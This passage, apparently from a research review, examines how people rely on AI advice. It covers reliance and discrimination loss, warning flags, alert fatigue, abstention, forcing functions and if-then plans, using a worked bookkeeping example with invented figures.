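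Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but much of the pattern would appear even without this difference in judgement. An earlier analysis of ten datasets found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and gave up their own correct answers 20% of the time. Suppose everyone has these habits on a yes-or-no task. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, someone who is 81% accurate alone would still score about 81% with a 73% accurate AI. Someone who is 55% accurate alone would score 63% with the same AI, ten points less than the AI alone. The weaker person loses more by keeping her own answers, even though both treat advice in the same way. The people who classified birds gained nine points, so better judgement, or the descriptions, probably helped them too.

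The meta-analysis compares overall accuracy, not accuracy on the cases where the AI fails. A person who is worse than the AI on average may be better on those cases, and ignoring the AI there would then improve accuracy. The effects also varied very widely between experiments, which the averages don't show.

People in these experiments also had little chance to find out where they were weaker. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, and saw a median of 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Where the AI explained its answers, human–AI combinations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g*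 = −0.31), while those with feedback tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain this result.

### Following the AI too much, or on the wrong cases

A person who is weaker than the AI overall usually knows some of the answers. Suppose she faces 100 questions with four options each, knows the answer to 20 and guesses the other 80. She gets 40 right (20 + 80 × 0.25). The AI gets half of each group right. If its errors are random, she and the AI disagree on 70 questions, 10 that she knows and 60 that she guessed.

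| What she does when they disagree | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 40 |
| Always follows the AI | 50 |
| Keeps only the 10 answers she knows | 60 |
| Keeps 10 of her answers, picked at random | 49 |
| Keeps the 10 she knows and 25 of her guesses | 52 |

The best policy is for the person to keep the 10 answers she knows and follow the AI on the rest. This scores ten points more than the AI alone, even though she is weaker than the AI. Someone who keeps 10 of her own answers at random follows the AI as often as she should, but on the wrong questions. Someone who keeps the 10 she knows and 25 guesses makes good choices about which answers to keep, but doesn't follow the AI often enough.

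In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two faults. The *baseline* is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better (50 here). The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers and picks the answer more likely to be right (60 here). *Reliance loss* is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom, even if she chooses the cases as well as possible, and is about 8 points in the last row of the table. *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by following it on the wrong cases, and is about 11 points in the row above. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which shows how much a person's own answers could add.

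They applied this to an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews, and found that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. Teaching people when to keep their own answers could not have helped much on such a task.

They also reanalysed four-option questions from a law school entrance test, which Bansal, Wu and colleagues had used in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with an AI about as accurate as people. People with the AI beat both the AI and people alone, but gained only a small part of what was possible. They followed the AI somewhat more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but correcting this would have gained them very little, because most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A usable description of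 where the AI fails addresses that problem, unlike general advice to be more sceptical.

The benchmark may be too demanding. Few texts in the data appear often enough to show how likely each answer is to be right, so Guo and colleagues mainly treated the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker knew them in advance. This can make people's discrimination loss look larger than it is, although a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. The ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, so on a yes-or-no task it cannot reverse an answer they agree on.

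### Looking it up, asking a colleague or declining to decide

In the example with 100 questions, neither the person nor the AI has the right answer to 30 of them. The person can get those right only with outside help or by working out an answer that neither of them proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts the latter as part of real collaboration.

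Most workers have such options. Suppose the bookkeeper is right on only 35% of mixed receipts, each error costs her client $15, and time costs $30 an hour. The figures here are invented.

| What she does with a mixed receipt | Chance of being right | Expected cost of errors | Cost of extra time or fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides for herself | 35% | $9.75 | $0 | $9.75 |
| Accepts the software's proposal | 40% | $9.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
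| Declines and passes it to an accountant | 98% | $0.30 | $8.00 | $8.30 |
| Asks a colleague | 70% | $4.50 | $3.00 | $7.50 |
| Looks up the tax rule | 90% | $1.50 | $5.00 | $6.50 |

If she could only choose between her own judgement and the software's, she should accept its proposal, and knowing where it fails would be worthless. But she can also look up the rule, so that knowledge saves her client $2.50 on each mixed receipt. If an error cost $100, declining would be the cheapest option, at $10, compared with $15 for looking up the rule.

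A good alternative also makes false alarms less harmful. If she looks up every receipt that she takes to be mixed, and is right on 90% of those she looks up, the formula becomes:

Team accuracy = 0.84 + 0.10*r* − 0.04*f*

Even if she looked up every receipt, she would score 90%, six points more than if she always followed the software. Her knowledge then mainly saves her time, because she can look up only 200 of every 1,000 receipts.

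Asking a colleague helps only if the colleague is better at these receipts, which the bookkeeper also has to judge. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, using advice well depends on assessing both one's own competence and the adviser's, and people often give valuable advice too little weight. A colleague who uses the same software may also have picked up its mistakes. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that formal work on complementarity has mostly studied one person working with one AI, although several people may contribute to a judgement in fields such as social services.

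Most experiments leave these options out, partly for good reasons. To tell whether a person and an AI do better together, researchers need to know how well each does alone, and if a participant looks up the answer, her score measures the source more than her own ability. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If participants can decline to decide, researchers also have to choose how many points "I don't know" is worth. Theoretical work often has the same restriction. Mozannar and colleagues define a third action, in which the person works out an answer together with the AI, but they leave it for future work and consider only using the AI or ignoring it.

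The assembly-line game, which had a compute button, and the 2008 process-control experiment were exceptions. When an experiment lets people choose only between the AI's answer and their own poor guess, knowing where the AI errs looks less useful than it is for someone who can check a reference book.

Researchers could test how much this matters by giving everyone the same lesson about which questions the AI tends to get wrong, then letting only half of them look up answers, which would take extra time. If that half looked things up mainly on those questions while the others kept following the AI on them, it would suggest that the others lacked a good alternative rather than that they ignored the lesson.

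## Telling users beforehand or at the moment of decision

A developer who knows that bookkeeping software is often wrong on mixed receipts can teach the bookkeeper this before she starts (onboarding) or put a notice beside each mixed receipt as it comes up (a *just-in-time flag*). After onboarding, she has to remember the rule and recognise the receipts it applies to, perhaps weeks later and in a hurry. A flag spares her both tasks, but it works only if the software can identify mixed receipts and she keeps reading the flags.

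Written documentation takes users even more effort than a lesson does. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) notes that the model card for GPT-4, which describes the model's abilities and limits, runs to over 60 pages. It adds that developers can't describe a system's limits just once, because the limits may change. A developer can update a flag along with the software, but everyone who took the old lesson would need a new one.

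Telling people about an AI's limits in advance can still affect how they judge later cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions to an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. One introduction explained that slight changes to a picture's rotation, blur or brightness could alter the AI's output a lot. It was the only one that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions tracked the AI's performance. But the set of 15 cases each person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants only rated the AI's predictions, so the experiment does not show whether they would have relied on it differently.

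Mozannar and colleagues made the one direct comparison between lessons given beforehand and recommendations on individual images. The lessons helped people find traffic lights, while the recommendations slowed people down without helping significantly. However, many of the recommendations came from vague descriptions, so better ones might have helped more.

The argument for flagging possible errors at the moment of decision is that users don't have to remember a lesson about where the AI errs or recognise when it applies, and people often fail at both. Flags improve decisions only if the system detects the right cases and users notice the flags, know what to do about them, and keep taking them seriously after seeing many.

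### Pointing out an unusual apartment

A flag can make people notice something already in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom. It priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000.

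In their fourth experiment, 800 crowdworkers each priced eight apartments, two of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everyone could see the number of rooms. For these two apartments, half of the participants also saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. The estimates of people who saw the message were significantly further from the model's inflated prices than those of people who didn't. Based on the published statistics, the difference was about a third of a standard deviation for each apartment, which is a modest effect.

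The message also countered a side effect of showing people the model's formula. Without the message, participants who saw the formula corrected the inflated prices less than those who saw only the model's estimate. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartments.

The message contained nothing about the model's accuracy or whether its price estimate was too high or too low. People had to work out for themselves that few buyers would pay $700,000 for two spare bathrooms. Most adults know enough about homes to do that, but a notice that a receipt lists both food and stationery helps only a bookkeeper who knows why the combination matters.

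The experiment also made flagging easy. The researchers had created the unusual apartments themselves, so no program had to find them, and the message never appeared with an apartment that the model had priced well. They proposed training a second model to detect unusual cases but left testing it to future work. Such a detector would miss some failure regions because an AI can also fail on common cases, such as the bookkeeper's mixed receipts, which make up a fifth of the total.

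### When the warning itself is unreliable

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained one model to look for another's errors. The model being checked predicted whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours, and it was right 80% of the time. The model checking it was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions. The researchers trained the tree on cases labelled by whether the first model had got them right, and it predicted this correctly only 66% of the time.

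They describe the result as an AI that can explain where and why it might err. But they worried that the tree's full reasoning would overwhelm people, so they showed participants only two percentages next to each answer: the AI's overall accuracy of 80% and its accuracy for "similar individuals", for example 82.5%. Participants therefore learned how often the AI erred on such people, but not why.

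The 272 participants were US adults. Some worked without an AI, some saw only its answers, and others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer or its accuracy on similar people. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on eight of these. The researchers chose the cases so that about half of the AI's errors came with a figure below 80%, which served as a warning, and the rest with a falsely reassuring figure above 80%.

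Behzad and colleagues report the odds that people's decisions matched the AI's. For a participant of average age and practice score, the odds correspond to roughly these rates.

| The AI's answer | Matched it when they saw the answer alone | With its accuracy on similar people | With its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Wrong, and the figure was low | 63% | 48% | 50% |
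| Wrong, and the figure was high | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| Wrong, all cases | 74% | 70% | 72% |

People followed the AI's wrong answers less when the figure was a warning and more when it was reassuring, so how often they followed wrong answers overall did not change significantly. The clearest benefit was that they accepted more of its correct answers. The earlier experiment with behavior descriptions gave weak evidence that warnings on some cases make people follow an AI more on the rest. The evidence here is stronger, although the cases without warnings came with a reassuring number.

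People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases got 81.5% right, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only its answers and 78.0% for those without an AI. Behzad and colleagues emphasise the significant gain over people without an AI, but they recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Judging by the published standard errors, the 2.5-point gain over people who saw only the answers could easily be chance. Behzad and colleagues also suggest that showing accuracy on similar cases calibrates trust slightly better than showing the AI's confidence, but those two groups did not differ significantly. Other experiments on showing a model's confidence have had mixed results, according to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024).

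A detector that is right 66% of the time may be too weak to produce useful flags. Suppose it flagged 66% of the bookkeeping software's errors and left 66% of its correct answers unflagged. In 1,000 receipts, it would flag 106 of the 160 errors and 286 of the 840 correct answers. The software would be right on 73% of the flagged receipts. A bookkeeper who gets 70% right by herself should ignore these flags, even though the software errs more often on flagged receipts.

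Once someone has described a type of case where an AI errs, finding those cases can be much easier than finding errors in general. For example, a program could flag every receipt that lists both groceries and stationery. But if the software gets these mixed receipts wrong because it can't interpret the product codes, it can't flag them either.

### Knowing what to do about a doubtful answer

A user who sees that an AI may be wrong still has to decide whether she would do any better. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) studied this problem in *"The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?"*, a preregistered experiment on how to display an AI's uncertainty. Showing the uncertainty along with the AI's recommendations improved neither team performance nor people's mental models of the AI, compared with showing the recommendations alone.

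Some participants also received guidance on the capabilities of both people and the AI. They were significantly better at keeping their own right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, which the researchers call correct self-reliance. Team performance also improved somewhat. Exploratory analyses suggested that the difficulty and type of case mattered more to how people handled uncertainty than their skill with numbers did.

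A plausible reason for the improvement is that guidance about what people are good at can help users judge their own chance of being right, which an uncertainty display does not show. However, the guidance also covered the AI's capabilities, so the improvement may have come from that part.

A developer could therefore use a lesson to teach users what to do and a flag to show them when to do it. The lesson might tell the bookkeeper to look up the tax rule when she sees a flag, because people with the rule in front of them usually do better than the software on mixed receipts. She would then need to remember only what the flag means.

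### How many false alarms a flag can survive

Suppose the software flags 100 mixed receipts and is wrong on 60 of them, so the other 40 flags cast doubt on right answers. An update then reduces the errors to 10, but the developer leaves the flag in place. The table uses the invented figures from earlier. The bookkeeper is right on 70% of receipts by herself, and a check costs $2, corrects 80% of errors and saves the client $15 per corrected error.

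| Of 100 flagged receipts | Software wrong on 60 | Software wrong on 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that cast doubt on a right answer | 40 | 90 |
| Correct decisions if she follows the software | 40 | 90 |
| Correct decisions if she judges for herself | 70 | 70 |
| Average loss avoided by checking one receipt | $7.20 | $1.20 |
| Chance that her first five flags are all false alarms | 1% | 59% |

If the software is wrong on 60 of the 100 flagged receipts, the flag is useful despite its 40 false alarms, because she gets 30 more decisions right by judging all 100 herself. If the software is wrong on only 10, she would get 20 fewer right by judging them herself, and a $2 check on each receipt would avoid an average loss of only $1.20. She is then right to ignore the flag, even though the software errs twice as often on flagged receipts as on ordinary ones (10% against 5%). A check is worthwhile for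 the client only if the software is wrong on at least 17 of the 100 receipts, and her own judgement is more accurate only if the software is wrong on more than 30.

A flag that loses credibility on one kind of case can also lose it on others. If the software uses the same yellow triangle for mixed receipts and foreign-currency receipts, a bookkeeper who has learned to dismiss it on mixed receipts may also dismiss it on foreign-currency ones, half of which the software gets wrong.

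Hospital software that warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that interact has long caused *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore alerts, including important ones, because so many are irrelevant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors overlook those that could prevent harm.

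Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, reports an average override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Reviewers judged from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, depending on the study.

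Overriding an alert may still be the right decision. Between 2019 and 2021, software at one large teaching hospital issued 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, and doctors overrode 88.2% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended something to the doctor in only 3.2% of cases. Many alerts were false alarms because the software checked for interactions over too long a period or didn't account for details about the patient. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of all the alerts, so refining one rule could have prevented many interruptions.

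A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in how often people respond appropriately. They also point out that fatigue should produce similar override rates across alert types. If doctors inappropriately override one type much more often than others, they may be misjudging the danger it warns of or struggling with a badly designed alert. In that case, explaining the danger more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

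The comparison with AI flags is imperfect because a drug alert warns doctors that their own decision may be wrong, whereas a flag warns users that the AI's answer may be wrong, which they may find easier to accept. But the experiments on flags were all short. Participants priced eight apartments or judged 40 incomes, so they had no time to get tired of the warnings. It is still unknown whether a bookkeeper would keep reading the flags after six months.

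### Leaving the answer blank

If the software can detect mixed receipts and its developer knows that it usually gets them wrong, it might be better for the software not to propose an answer at all. This is called *abstention*. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) includes a similar industry guideline, "avoid showing results when confidence is low". A rule based on confidence can miss known failures, though, because an AI can be confident and wrong.

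Unlike a flag, abstention does not depend on the bookkeeper reading anything, and it keeps a wrong proposal from influencing her, as misleading predictions influenced the nurses in the intensive care experiment. But she also loses the answers that would have been right. *Never the Number* (2026) describes the choice as weighing the burden of an unnecessary question to the user against the harm of a wrong action.

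The table shows how abstention would affect the bookkeeper's results. She is right on 70% of the receipts she decides for herself, unless the table gives a different figure.

| What the software does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Proposes an answer on every receipt, and she follows it | 840 |
| Flags the 200 mixed receipts, and she acts on half of the flags | 870 |
| Leaves the 200 mixed receipts blank | 900 |
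| Leaves them blank, but she gets only 35% of them right | 830 |
| Leaves blank every receipt flagged by the 66% accurate detector | 828 |

Abstention works best when the software can reliably identify the region where it errs and the person is clearly better there. If either condition fails, abstaining can do more harm than letting the software answer everything. It also prevents the bookkeeper from comparing the software's answer with her own, when a difference could have prompted her to look up the rule. And if an update fixes the problem with mixed receipts, she won't notice, because she never sees what the software would have proposed.

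Blank fields also take time to fill in. A bookkeeper with forty receipts left before five o'clock may guess, or paste the receipts into another chatbot with the same weakness.

People can also set rules in advance for when the AI decides alone, which is called *conditional delegation*. In 2022, Vivian Lai and colleagues tried this with online comment moderation, having people write rules for when they trusted a model to act instead of reviewing its decisions one by one. The bookkeeper could similarly let the software book ordinary receipts by itself and send her only the mixed ones.

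*r* and *f* now depend on how well the software sorts the receipts, rather than on whether she remembers a warning or doubts too much. If it sorts them perfectly, 900 of 1,000 decisions will be correct, the most she could get right using her knowledge of mixed receipts. She also saves almost four and a half hours by not having to look at 800 ordinary receipts for 20 seconds each.

The drawback is that nobody looks at the 40 ordinary receipts that the software gets wrong. A bookkeeper who glanced at every receipt might have caught a few of them. More seriously, the software may have a failure region that nobody has described yet, and its errors there would enter the accounts unchecked. Someone would need to check a random sample of the delegated receipts, and a larger sample after each update.

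### Instructions and oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to supply instructions that cover a system's limitations, including known circumstances that may affect its accuracy. Under Article 14, providers must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output.

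These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Neither article specifically requires flagging cases in a known failure region, so a provider may describe the region in the instructions and leave the user to remember it and recognise the cases that fall within it.

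## Prompts and forcing functions that turn knowledge into action

A developer who describes a failure region in the instructions can also add a step to the interface that makes users stop and apply what they have read. Such a step, called a *cognitive forcing function*, makes the user think before accepting the AI's output. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

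Different steps address different problems, as the table shows for a bookkeeper who already knows about mixed receipts.

| What she has to do | Problem it addresses | What it still leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Is this one of the listed cases?" | She doesn't think to compare the receipt with the rule | Judging whether the receipt fits the description |
| Enter her own answer first | The software's proposal becomes her starting point (*anchoring*) | Having a good answer, and keeping it if the software disagrees |
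| Wait for the proposal to appear | Haste | Using the time to think |
| Follow a plan: "If the receipt lists X, I will check Y" | She means to check but forgets | Noticing X |
| Verify every proposal | She leaves the checking to the software | Finding the time |

The question about listed cases and the if-then plan both use her knowledge of where the AI errs. The other steps apply to every receipt, so they may make her doubt good proposals as well as bad ones.

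### Three ways to make people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions with 199 crowdworkers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed removing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

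Two ordinary designs showed the AI's proposal immediately, with estimates of how each replacement would affect carbohydrates and flavour. One of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The forcing functions showed the same proposal and estimates in different ways:

- *On demand*: participants saw the proposal only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: participants chose first, then saw the proposal and could change their choice.
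- *Wait*: participants saw the proposal after 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Some participants also worked without an AI. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored questions for each, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| Choice of the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
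| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The benefit was smaller for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got 9% of these decisions right with forcing functions and 3% with the ordinary designs. Overreliance on these decisions fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference.

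Forcing functions did not make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. By a rough calculation from the averages, when it was right, people chose the right ingredient to remove about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing functions. The difference could be chance, but a drop of that size when the AI was right would cancel most of the gain when it was wrong.

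Participants did not know what kind of mistake the AI made, but they could have found it. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and whenever the AI was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrates was missing from the list. With an instruction to compare the list with the plate, they would have known how to use their 30 seconds.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether extra time, answering first or choosing to see the proposal helped. Pham and colleagues suggest that answering first may help because it gives people another answer to compare with the AI's. They recommend that people think of at least one other plausible answer and ask what observation would show that the AI is wrong. Knowing the failure region makes that question easier to answer. For the bookkeeper, the observation would be a private item among the office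 supplies.

Users rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not find the task harder. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, though neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well it protects them from the AI's errors. They base this on a correlation between higher ratings for trust and preference and worse performance when the AI was wrong. That correlation could just mean that trusting people follow bad advice more often.

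The benefits also went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Using knowledge of where the AI errs would be one way to choose those cases.

### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o. The 400 crowdworkers they recruited answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw the advice and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time.

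One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

| Advice on the logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
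| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

These rates cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and the last column is calculated from them. People accepted significantly less wrong advice both when words were highlighted and when the answer was left out. They also accepted less right advice, but not significantly so. With the reminder, they accepted wrong advice less often (*p* = 0.05) and right advice slightly more often. The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (*p* = 0.04), and it took people little extra time.

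The reminder in effect asks people to verify everything, but its success is weak evidence for requiring this, because the result came from two questions per person and was one of several comparisons. When people estimated beans, no change significantly improved the ratio. In that task, people who had to work out the model's final figure moved towards helpful advice in 67% of cases and towards unhelpful advice in 57%, compared with 91% and 85% for plain advice. They seem to have used less advice of both kinds. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

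Everyone had answered before seeing the advice, so even the group with plain advice was using a forcing function, yet that group accepted more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found something similar with 108 people who answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Participants corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, but gave up 46% of their right answers when it was wrong. They could compare their first answer with the AI's, but apparently had no good way to tell which was better.

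Participants then answered a third time with one of six aids. Two were meant to make them reflect, by having them rate their own confidence or answer questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but only 18 people used each aid, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### An extra click that came with the AI's score

Information about where the AI errs could give people a reason to keep their own answer. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, combined this information with a forcing function. They asked 100 people exam questions in four subjects. Participants could press a button to see the answer from text-davinci-003, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. The researchers lowered the model's accuracy in two subjects, so that it was right on about 30% of questions in foreign policy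 and mathematics, 60% in computer science and 90% in biology.

In one group, people who had beaten the AI's average in a short quiz on a subject had to click a second button to see the AI's answers in that subject. Beside the button, they saw how many questions out of ten the AI usually got right in the subject and how many they could expect to get right themselves. So they learned from the message both where the AI tended to err and that they would probably do better on their own.

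This group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had seen the extra button and the AI was right far more often than they were. They guessed that the AI would get 55% of biology questions right, compared with 60% in the other group. This small difference fits the idea that doubting the AI in its weak subjects led people to doubt it in its best one too. Both groups scored 67% in biology, so looking less often did no measurable harm there.

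The experiment cannot show whether the figures or the extra click made people look less often, because both always came together. Some participants said that knowing the AI would mostly be wrong had influenced them, which suggests that the figures mattered. After each question, both groups also learned whether they had been right and, if they had looked at the AI's answer, whether it had been right, so they could discover its weak subjects even without a warning. The researchers recorded only final answers, so nobody can calculate how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

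### If-then plans

The bookkeeper may intend to check mixed receipts and still forget when one arrives. Psychologists have studied this problem with goals in general. An *implementation intention* is a plan that specifies when, where and how someone will act, usually in the form "If situation Y arises, I will do X." According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, such a plan strongly links a cue to a response, so the situation prompts the action.

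*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found that these plans helped people achieve their goals, with an average effect of *d* = 0.65. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people who only have the goal. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests. Average effects on thoughts, feelings and behaviour ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. They were larger when plans had an if-then form, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan.

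This evidence concerns goals in areas such as health, relationships and the environment, and may not apply to decisions about AI advice. A plan seems most likely to help a bookkeeper who wants to check mixed receipts and can tell which ones are mixed. It would help less if she had decided that checking wasn't worth her time, and not at all if a receipt listed the printer paper only by a product code.

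A plan might still have an advantage over a general warning. The plan "If I see food and stationery on one receipt, I will look up the rule" gives her no reason to doubt a receipt for fuel. If she follows it closely, it should raise the recognition rate, *r*, with little effect on the false-alarm rate, *f*.

### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

People who follow a rule to verify everything don't have to remember where a system fails. Research on driver assistance compares these two approaches. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and lane-keeping assistance helps steer it within its lane. Both can fail in many situations that manufacturers know about.

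DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, made two videos of about eight minutes each. One listed 20 situations in which cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane-keeping may not. The other emphasised the driver's responsibility and showed only two failures. Each failure appeared twice, first with the driver looking at a phone and crashing, then with the driver watching the road and taking over.

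In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), about 60 drivers each watched one of the two videos online and described what they would do in a series of dashcam clips, half of which required them to take over. The study found no difference between the videos in what drivers knew about driver assistance systems or how they intended to rely on them. Both videos lowered trust in situations where the systems might fail. Interviews suggested that the list of limitations could also put off drivers who had never used the systems.

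Drivers' behaviour did differ in a later simulator experiment. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) compared both kinds of training with no training, in a car that monitored whether drivers were paying attention. When nothing on the road suggested trouble ahead, drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer long looks away (three seconds or more) than the other two groups. They also took over sooner than those who had learned the limitations.

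But untrained drivers also took over sooner than that group, according to the abstract by DeGuzman and colleagues. Learning about the limitations therefore seems to have made people slower to react. Perhaps they were trying to remember whether a situation was on the list, or felt confident that they would know when the car needed help. Either explanation would be a reason to teach bookkeepers fewer rules, but neither has been tested directly.

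The two videos in the online study also differed in what they showed. The responsibility video showed vivid crashes and what the driver should have done, while the knowledge video listed situations. Showing the right action may have mattered more than the message about responsibility. Drivers may also need practice in spotting danger, since Wang (2024) concluded that novices need training in hazard perception as well as in the system's limitations.

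Drivers have to watch the road anyway, whereas verifying every receipt is extra work. At the earlier $2 per check, verifying them all would cost slightly more than it saves the client, while checking only the mixed receipts would save more than it costs. A duty to verify everything makes sense when checking is easy or mistakes have very serious consequences, as with citations in a court filing.

### Testing the lesson and the forcing function together

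Researchers have mostly tested forcing functions on people who don't know where the AI fails, and taught people where it fails without adding a forcing function. Mozannar and colleagues combined lessons with recommendations on individual cases, but a recommendation gives people an instruction to follow without requiring them to think first. Collins and colleagues combined the AI's score with an extra click but did not test the two separately.

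An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects. Half of the participants would have a lesson about the failure region. Half of those with the lesson, and half of those without it, would have to enter their own answer before seeing the AI's. The table shows possible results for the bookkeeping software, where *r* and *f* are the shares of mixed and ordinary receipts, respectively, on which people set its proposal aside and decide for themselves. These values are invented, and the first formula for team accuracy gives the resulting accuracy.

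| | Sees the proposal immediately | Has to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson about mixed receipts | *r* = 0, *f* = 0: 84.0% | *r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.3: 79.8% |
| Lesson about mixed receipts | *r* = 0.3, *f* = 0.05: 84.8% | *r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05: 87.8% |

In this example, having to answer first lowers accuracy by 4.2 points among people without the lesson, because they keep their own answers whether the proposal is good or bad. Among people with the lesson, it raises accuracy by 3 points, because they know when to keep their answer. A researcher who tested only the forcing function would reject it, and one who tested only the lesson would probably miss its 0.8-point gain.

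The difference between those two effects, 7.2 points here, is the *interaction*. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. As in the earlier design, researchers would need to score right and wrong advice separately, inside and outside the failure region.

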